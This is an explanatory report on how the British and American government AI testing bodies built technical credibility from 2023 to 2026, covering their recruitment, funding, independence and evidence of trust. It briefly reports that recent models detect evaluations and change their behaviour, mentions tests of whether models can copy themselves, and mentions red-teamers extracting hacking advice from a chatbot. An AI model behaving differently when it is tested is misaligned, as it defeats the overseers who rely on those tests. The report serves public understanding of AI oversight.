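# How New Government AI Testing Bodies Built Technical Credibility, 2023–2026

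## What government AI testing bodies do and what makes them credible

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that examine advanced AI models to find out what the models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop them from giving harmful help. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed. The British body (the UK institute) began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The American body (the US centre), which is in the Commerce Department, started as an AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI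 in 2026.

These bodies mostly test frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at the time. The governments at Bletchley used much the same definition, describing them as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day. A frontier model from 2023 is therefore far behind the frontier now. The UK institute never planned to test every frontier model. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, using rough proxies such as the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use the model.

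An evaluation is a structured test of a model, such as a bank of biology questions, a week in which experts try to talk the model past its safeguards, or an experiment on how well people do a task with and without the model's help. An evaluation can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't easily show that a model is unable to, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. The British government acknowledged this problem in the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which identified evaluators' underestimation of models as a possible research topic. The paper also ruled out declaring any system "safe".

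Developers already ran their own tests, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the public shouldn't rely on companies to "mark their own homework", as UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported. The founding paper gave more specific reasons for government testing. Developers' tests followed no common standard of quality, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also needed to understand the technology before they could write sensible rules for it. Finally, the paper argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because those draw on very sensitive knowledge. That last reason seems to me the strongest, since it would hold even if every developer were perfectly honest.

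### Testers and regulators

Most government AI testing bodies can report what they find to the developer, to ministers and sometimes to the public. They cannot require a developer to hand over a model, disclose an incident or make changes, and they cannot block a release. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers over AI companies. Regulators in other fields can compel companies to act. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, can issue recalls, require new labels and withdraw a device's marketing authorisation, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

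The UK institute has been open about the limits of its role. Its founding paper said it was "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute described its work as a "secondary check" and offered developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has said that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Part of the reason is that, in a discussion of outside evaluators, the institute judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. A legal power to certify would therefore not be enough to make certificates reliable.

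The difference between a tester and a regulator matters most when they disagree with a developer. A regulator's view prevails unless a court overturns it, while a tester can only advise. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the UK institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements includes the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to halt deployment.

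British ministers have taken conflicting positions on AI testing. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, on the grounds that Britain might lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026). In the United States, the commitments on frontier AI that the White House and leading companies released together are also voluntary, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026).

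A weak testing body can still belong to a strong state, and developers who deal with its scientists know that other government officials stand behind them. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes this to the US government rather than to any technical or business problem.

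### The first institutes, as they stood in 2024

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that all three were technical bodies inside government, had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and had no regulatory powers. The institutes' work fell into research, standards and cooperation (with industry, academics and other governments), and all of it involved evaluations.

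The institutes were more alike in design than in progress. By 2024, Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, so there was in effect one institute whose published tests could be used to judge the new kind of institution.

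Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory power was mostly an advantage, because it kept the institutes small, quick, expert and out of political fights over a valuable industry. But they suggested that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused might face stronger enforcement later. These two points are in tension, because if developers cooperate partly to avoid a law, a minister who rules the law out removes one of their reasons to cooperate. They also gave the case for putting expertise and regulatory power in one agency, which might produce technically sounder rules, and noted a worry about capture, meaning that a tester that depends on companies' goodwill may go easy on them.

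These findings describe October 2024, and some are now out of date. The study counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. Two years later, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) put the number at ten countries besides Britain. The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. It belonged to the science ministry in 2024, but its government page now places it in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It still has no legal power to make a company share a model.

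### Credible to whom

A testing body that cannot compel anyone has to persuade, so it needs technical credibility, which is the belief among informed outsiders that its findings are competent and honest enough to act on. Political scientists use a broader term, organisational reputation, which *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) defines as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across "a network of multiple audiences". An AI testing body has at least four such audiences, and they want different things.

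Developers want testers who find real flaws, keep trade secrets and don't waste engineers' time before a launch. Other governments want results they can use without repeating the work, and some assurance that the tester isn't promoting its own country's companies. Researchers want to see the method. The public mostly can't assess a method and relies on simpler impressions. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government who wrote a history of the FDA, told the Harvard Gazette that the general public finds the agency's reputation compelling because people believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right" (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010).

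The same decision can make a testing body more credible to one audience and less credible to another. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests, and that it would publish only some of its results. Developers have good reason to like this policy, but academics who want to check a finding must, in effect, take it on trust.

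Carpenter's history, *Reputation and Power* (2010), divides an agency's reputation into four parts. A review of the book by Henry Miller, a former FDA official, Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, quotes the question that goes with each. Applied to an AI tester they come out roughly as follows:

- Performance: did the agency get it right? Were the dangers it reported real, and did it miss any?
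- Technical skill: does it have the know-how and methods to get it right, whatever happened in a given case?
- Procedure: does it follow accepted rules, for instance by treating every developer alike and settling in advance when it will publish?
- Morality: does it care about the people its decisions affect, and has anyone captured it or leaned on it improperly?

Suppose a testing body has twenty excellent security experts but no written policy on publication. In March, its staff break one company's safeguards in two days and publish the result that week. In May, they find the same flaw in a second company's model, the company's chief executive calls a minister, and the report appears in August. Both findings are correct and the staff are clearly skilled, but the body's procedure is poor, and the first company will reasonably ask why it got no such delay. Outsiders may also start to wonder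 whether the industry has captured the body, even if the minister did nothing.

An AI tester's performance is harder to judge than a drug regulator's. When a tester warns of a danger and no harm follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer fixed the flaw in time or the warning was wrong. Rost also notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so a test that finds no problems may not show how the model behaves for customers. Audiences therefore have to rely more on the tester's skill and procedures, which they can see sooner.

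The FDA is also an imperfect guide because it has powers that a body like the UK institute lacks. In Carpenter's account, a good reputation supports three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to require a company to do something or to stop. Gatekeeping power comes from the rule that a product needs approval before anyone may sell it. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the methods and vocabulary that everyone in a field uses. The FDA has all three, but a body like the UK institute can hope only for conceptual power, by inventing tests that others adopt.

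Miller doubts that reputation explains as much as Carpenter thinks. He argues that regulators serve their own bureaucratic interests, and that they grow too cautious because the public notices a harmful drug they approved but rarely notices a useful one they delayed. An AI tester that misses a danger may take public blame, as the FDA would. But if it raises a false alarm, it harms a developer, who notices at once and can decline to share the next model. Voluntary access therefore gives AI testers a reason for restraint that drug regulators don't have. They could respond by gathering better evidence before raising concerns, or by not raising them at all.

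### What counts as evidence of credibility

It is hard to observe directly whether people find a testing body credible, so the evidence has to come from what they do. Six signs are useful, though each can mislead: developers repeatedly give the body access, they fix problems it finds, other bodies reuse its tools, outsiders cite its work, other teams replicate its results, and it publishes results that somebody powerful would rather not see.

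Repeated access suggests that a developer found the testers competent and discreet. It may also mean that the developer found them harmless and likes being able to tell customers that a government looked at the model. A loss of access doesn't always reflect the developer's own judgment either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

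A fix is better evidence because it takes the developer some effort, but it is hard to find out what the fix was. A company may have planned the change anyway, or blocked the exact prompts the testers used while leaving the underlying weakness alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. That is a real achievement, but readers can't tell from a count how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers repaired.

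The reuse of tools is easy to verify. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. This reuse is conceptual power in Carpenter's sense. But it shows that the software is good and free, and a team can use Inspect without believing a particular result that the UK institute got with it.

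Citation is the weakest of the six signs of credibility. People may cite work to attack it, out of courtesy, or because it makes them look good. A developer that quotes a reassuring government result in its launch materials shows only that the result was convenient. It is stronger evidence of credibility when someone cites a finding that goes against their own interests, or changes a decision because of it.

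Replication is the sign of credibility that matters most to researchers, and the one that secrecy hinders most. To repeat a test, another team needs the method and the same version of the model, and it will usually have neither if the model is unreleased. Replication is easier with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Agreement between two teams can be weaker evidence than it seems if both used the same software and questions, since they may have repeated the same mistake.

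Publishing unwelcome results is evidence of a tester's independence, but only if they are unwelcome to someone who could hurt the tester. A harsh report on a foreign rival's model may please the government that funds the work, and a harsh report is not necessarily accurate. Withheld results are hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute says that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for making a weapon, but it could also be used as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

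## 2023: hiring frontier AI researchers into the British government

The British government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023 and announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April. Testing dangerous models was a small part of the plan then. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and wanted businesses and public services to adopt them. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They included safety largely as a way to win the trust that adoption would need.

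Ministers founded the Foundation Model Taskforce largely to spread the use of AI. They copied its design from the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team from the Covid pandemic that could take decisions quickly. In June they appointed a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By then their priority had moved to safety research ahead of the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. After the summit, when the taskforce was little more than six months old, they split its original job in two. The new AI Safety Institute took over the research and evaluations, while the ministry kept the search for public-sector uses of AI, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

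The taskforce was formally an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government. The department's top official answered for the taskforce's spending, under the usual Treasury controls, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

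A ministry in that position has to solve a hiring problem before it can test anything. It needs experts to judge candidates, and good researchers don't want to be the only one on staff.

### How Hogarth recruited

Hogarth's own contacts were the first advantage in hiring. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, founded the music start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and invested early in Anthropic. The government mentioned his "connections across the AI sector" when it appointed him. They seem to have helped. That autumn, he wrote that he had discovered on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that researchers he hadn't known about were telling their friends to join.

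In September 2023, he announced an advisory board that included AI scientists and security officials. Among the scientists were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models behave as intended. The officials included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, represented people who would use AI at work. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also helping to prepare the summit for the prime minister.

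The board required little of everyone involved, because its members could lend their names and some time without leaving their jobs. Bengio's presence could give some reassurance to researchers who wondered whether the government was serious, and those who wanted to study biological or cyber threats could see that the people with the secret knowledge were involved. But the board's members were only advisers, so other people had to build the tests.

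Some academics joined on part-time or temporary terms. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Academics who keep their university jobs give up little by joining or leaving, and Krueger went back to his after about six months.

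Hogarth also brought in outside organisations that already knew how to test models. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before releases, checking whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on hacking risks, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of social effects. The taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by the following February. These partnerships let it start work before it was fully staffed, but few people worked in this field, and Christiano, one of the advisers, had co-founded the research centre that ARC Evals came from.

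Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street, to run the civil service side. Hogarth considered the civil service team as important as the technical one, and he said Ilott had "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who managed the Manhattan Project. Researchers from industry were unlikely to know how to get contracts, computers or new hires through a British ministry.

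Senior hires then began to attract others. In October 2023 the taskforce recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had run an ethics team at Twitter. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that a potential recruit told him and Rajkumar in July 2023 that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024, along with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Hogarth then invited researchers who would love to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal to apply.

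None of this closed the gap in pay. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second report that persuading leading researchers to join was its hardest challenge, and Hogarth admitted, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn a lot. Hogarth offered recruits a place on the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, computing power on a scale university researchers rarely had, and the access to models that companies had promised. The job advertisements quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* included one for people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work".

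### Counting years of experience

Hogarth reported to the public much as a founder reports to investors. His main measure of progress, which he called "our core KPI" (key performance indicator), was his research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The total rose from 3 years when he arrived to more than 50 after 11 weeks, 150 by the end of October 2023, and 168 in January 2024.

This was a sensible measure in the summer of 2023 because the ministry lacked people who had worked on advanced models. A headcount would have looked just as good if Hogarth had hired twenty new graduates.

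Combined years of experience are a much weaker measure of an institution's skill, because ten people with one year each count the same as one person with ten. Hogarth's reports don't define frontier experience or specify whether a part-time professor counts in full. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers mentioned in the same report, they averaged more than seven years each. Irving, one of the most senior people in the field, had spent only about eight years in machine learning, so either the team was remarkably experienced or the definition was broad.

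The total can also rise without any hiring. If time served at the institute counts, 23 people together add almost two years every month, which may account for several of the 18 years gained between November and January.

The more serious problem is that the number left out expertise in fields other than AI. The institute's first tests of misuse covered chemical and biological weapons and hacking, but a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory would have added nothing to the number, and neither would a skilled hacker who had never worked on AI. A test of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen is worth little unless somebody on the team knows how to grow one. The number also favoured recruits from a handful of companies, because few other places offered frontier experience, and it did not measure whether the team's findings were right. By May 2024, when Hogarth wrote the AI Security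 Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he was giving the number of researchers instead.

### From 23 researchers to about 200 staff

That number was 23 in February 2024, when the target was 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It was over 30 in May. Leung became chief technology officer that spring, and the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who lived near the big AI companies.

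The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. A month later, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*, put the total at approximately 200, with more than 100 technical staff and the rest working on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The newspaper's figure therefore probably covers only technical staff. On that basis, the technical team had more than quadrupled in a little over two years.

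The New York Times reported that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses), was 25 and had come from Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

The £145,000 salary ceiling seems to have more to do with what the British state is willing to pay an official than with the institute's budget. If a hundred technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million the institute receives each financial year, though that money also covers computing, grants and other staff. The ceiling is already well above the £100,000 starting point of the advertised salary range for the institute's director.

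### Hiring without open competition

Recruitment rules, as well as money, made hiring difficult. British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, but the institute was recruiting people who expected to start about a week after applying. In 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "class approvals".

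The legal basis is section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exemption, and the institute has relied on the one for temporary appointments. Departments can often use that exemption themselves, subject to audit, but the Commission normally has to approve each case in advance if the post is senior or pays a senior official's salary.

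This clearance requirement applies to AI engineers because of their pay. The threshold is the bottom of the second senior pay band, which was £98,000 from April 2024 according to the UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024). A programmer with no staff and no policy responsibilities could therefore need the same clearance as a senior manager, and could already have a company's job offer while waiting for it.

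With a class approval, the Commission agrees to a type of appointment before anyone knows who will fill it. The institute argued that it had to set up quickly for an urgent purpose and that the skills it needed weren't available elsewhere in government. In return, it accepted conditions on the kinds of role and on how it selected people, including several technical and behavioural interviews. It must also regularly report details of each appointee. The Commission first approved a few posts, allowed more as the reporting improved, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

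The institute had already been using exemptions heavily. DSIT said in *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*, a reply to a freedom of information request, that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service then lacked.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 senior appointments to the institute under the new scheme, which the Commission recorded between April and October 2025. The appointees include a head of testing, a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several people whose title is simply software engineer or research engineer. All 15 appointments were for 24 months.

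Skipping open competition helps an agency build a reputation for technical skill but can weaken its reputation for fair procedure. It invites the suspicion that insiders are hiring their friends, especially in a field this small. The interviews, the monitoring and the published names partly address that suspicion. The Commission also reviewed exceptional appointments across government in 2024, after several had attracted attention, and was largely satisfied, though a follow-up in December 2025 found that only about half of organisations had fully adopted its recommendations. Neither review focused on the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, but the page they link to in support is the Commission's article about its own scheme, which is better evidence of how the scheme works than of how good the recruits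 were.

The time limits make it harder for the institute to keep its staff and their knowledge. If all of its hundred technical staff had two-year terms and nobody stayed on, it would have to replace fifty a year, or about one a week, to remain the same size. The true figure must be lower, because the Commission can approve extensions and the rules allow some temporary staff to become permanent. Even so, the 15 appointments from 2025 all come up for a decision in 2027. People who leave take knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which of a company's engineers will answer a question in the week before a launch.

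Short terms also have advantages. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so it helps to have a steady supply of people who have just worked on them, and a researcher who would not spend a whole career in government may agree to two years. The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) to put the taskforce's work on a permanent footing. Many of the people whose skill gave the resulting permanent institution its credibility still came on fixed terms.

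### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Given his preferred number, Hogarth almost had to hire from the companies that the institute would test. Leung came from OpenAI. Irving came from DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google Brain. Pawan Mudigonda, one of the current research directors, is also a former DeepMind scientist. Critics can reasonably object that such hires may still hold shares in a developer, hope to return to one, or sincerely share their former colleagues' outlook.

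Shares are the easiest of these to deal with. When the government appointed Hogarth, it announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them, including his stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all." He called the choice expensive but right. Few officials can offer such costly proof that they have no financial interest in a company, although the sale settles only the question of shares.

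All the taskforce's appointees were subject to DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest and to the civil service's business appointment rules, which cover jobs taken after leaving government. In September 2026, the case of Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the 2023 advisory board, raised public questions about how much reassurance clearance under such rules provides.

Clifford had gone on to write the government's plan for AI and was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and intended to remain chair of ARIA. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved measures to manage it, but MPs still objected. A committee letter published by UK Parliament expressed concern about the move to "a global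 lobbying role". Five days after starting at Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. He presented the decision as his own, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. After the announcement, the chair of a select committee still insisted that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

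The affair doesn't implicate the institute's testers, since Clifford had been an adviser three years earlier and the disputed post was at another agency. But it does weaken the common reply that a department has reviewed and approved a possible conflict of interest, because a department had done so here and Parliament was not reassured.

Rules cannot deal with an outlook that researchers share with their former employers. Someone who learned to evaluate models at OpenAI may look hard for the dangers that OpenAI worries about and give less thought to others. Chowdhury's brief stay could be read as a sign of this, since she was the early senior hire best known for work on social harms and had left by February 2024. Hogarth said she left partly to concentrate on other projects. He also gave the institute's work on social effects to Summerfield, a research director, so her departure is weak evidence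 that the institute neglected the subject.

The best argument for hiring from the developers is that a government that refused to do so in 2023 would have had very few people who had worked on a frontier model, and would have had to rely on what the companies told it. The institute also hired from universities and the intelligence agencies. There is little sign that its testers have gone easy on their former employers. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, and Davies's team had needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

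If the recruits do share a bias, it may be towards seeing more danger than a neutral observer would. People who accept a large pay cut to look for catastrophic risks presumably think those risks are likely enough to justify it, and the taskforce advertised for people who cared about long-term implications. Selling shares would not correct this bias, which is separate from any loyalty to an old employer.

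### Where people went afterwards

Most of the senior staff known to have left the institute did not join AI companies, which suggests that it was not mainly a route to jobs there. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy. Ilott stayed in government, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he had been appointed to run a new AI Taskforce for the prime minister. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she had become the institute's vice-chair and taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

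The largest known loss was to a nonprofit. In June 2026 Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, and researchers from its alignment team joined scientists from another research group, Timaeus, to found a new organisation. Its launch announcement, *Sequent*, set out plans for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Later, under the name Resolution, it received a $160 million grant. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders promised pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but did not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff. So the institute has to compete for researchers with charities, which can also offer a mission, as well as with OpenAI and Google.

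This record is too incomplete to settle the argument about returns to industry. It covers senior people, whose moves make the news. The Commission's lists give names and dates for new arrivals but not where anyone goes next. A red-teamer who left for a developer after two years could easily go unnoticed.

Turnover among the leaders is easier to see. Of the three research directors Hogarth named in February 2024, the AI Security Institute now lists only Summerfield among its leaders. In May 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ. The permanent job was advertised with an expectation, but no contractual duty, of staying at least three years. It went to Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Between June and September, the chief scientist left and the chief technology officer gave up her full-time role, but Hogarth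 is still the chair.

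## 2023 to 2024: founding a US institute inside the national standards agency

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up an AI Safety Institute (the US centre) through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency founded in 1901. Britain had given much the same job to a new unit that Ian Hogarth was assembling and that reported to the prime minister. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that week giving the department a list of tasks on AI. The US centre was supposed to help with these tasks, mainly by evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards for testing them.

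### Why the job went to NIST

NIST specialises in measurement. Its scientists set the national standards for weights and measures, created a standard for DNA profiling and studied the steel of the World Trade Center after the 2001 attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that NIST had 3,400 staff and about as many guest researchers and students, and that five people had won Nobel prizes for work there. NIST also had long experience in AI. It had worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and on bias in facial recognition for decades, and in January 2023 it published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI.

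Companies were used to working with NIST, no doubt partly because it couldn't punish them. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, defended its lack of regulatory power in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. She argued that the centre had to stay nimble because frontier models were so new and changed so fast, and that companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since few things could hold the industry back more than a serious accident.

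The administration gave the one compulsory measure it wanted to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department. Developers would have to tell the bureau about any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, roughly ten times as many as most models then on the market, and about their red-teaming of it. This let NIST stay out of regulation, but it also meant that the government's testers did not control the one legal power to demand information about the models they wanted to test. The bureau was still writing the rules in July 2024.

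Hogarth's closeness to the prime minister had brought him money and quick decisions, but a unit like his depends on the prime minister staying interested. NIST had admirers in both American parties. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the agency "sort of the adults in the room" in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. She liked that its staff were permanent employees who did not owe their jobs to whoever was in power.

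### The first leaders, and the objections to Paul Christiano

The institute had no named leaders for its first three months. The Department of Commerce named the first two in February 2024, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, was a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had helped drive the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was the NIST scientist who had led work on the risk guide.

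In April, the Department of Commerce named five more leaders in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*: a Stanford political scientist, an anthropologist who had run research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies, a White House technology official, a Commerce administrator, and Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Of the seven leaders, only Tabassi came directly from NIST.

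Christiano, who had sat on Hogarth's advisory board, was the kind of researcher the British were trying to recruit. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. His new job was to design and run tests of models' abilities that mattered to national security.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over him. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, would compromise the centre's objectivity. One source alleged that the department had secretly rushed him through hiring. The appointment reportedly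 came directly from Raimondo.

The department later confirmed the appointment, but nobody has publicly confirmed the rest of the report, which relied on at least two anonymous sources. Ars Technica looked for NIST employees who had publicly suggested they might leave and found none, and the department does not comment on staffing. Some scientists at NIST may well have been angry, but the evidence doesn't show how many were or whether anyone resigned.

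A more serious worry, which would have applied to almost anyone in Christiano's post, was whether NIST could measure the risks it now had to evaluate. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the executive order required, but he also sympathised with the scientists. NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he said, and now it had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". A NIST physicist who checks the radiation dose of a mammogram can compare it with a physical standard, but there is no standard unit for how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to poison people.

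Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already raised a similar concern openly. In December 2023, they wrote to NIST that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism. They also complained that NIST had announced no competitive process for the centre's planned research grants, and they were particularly worried about a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank. This letter is much better evidence of doubts about the centre than the resignation story, because the critics signed it.

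### Ten million dollars a year

The executive order provided no money for the centre, and Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate". In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would get up to $10 million for the centre. Szakal (2024) told the agency's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that NIST would take this money from its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million.

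The rest of the agency was struggling too. NIST froze hiring, took fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and cut back some programmes, according to Taylor (2024). About 63% of its research buildings fell below federal standards, according to a National Academies estimate that NIST publicised. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the overall funding cut of about 10% "devastating" in Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024). Money spent on the new centre was unavailable to other NIST laboratories, which may have made the centre less popular with colleagues.

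The administration asked for much more the following year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 posts for all its AI work, including the centre, on top of $35 million and 28 posts. With the money, NIST expected to use new test facilities to evaluate three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in 2025 and twelve in 2029. Without it, NIST expected to evaluate none in any year. Agencies have a motive to make such forecasts gloomy, but NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, also told Congress that things would be "very, very tough" without more money for the centre, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

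The increase never came. Here is what the centre received in each American fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

- **2024:** up to $10 million, from NIST's existing budget.
- **2025:** no new arrangement. Congress extended the 2024 funding structure until the end of September 2025, as Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, noted in a letter on NIST's funding.
- **2026:** up to $10 million, out of at least $55 million for AI at NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another advocacy group, gave the same figures.
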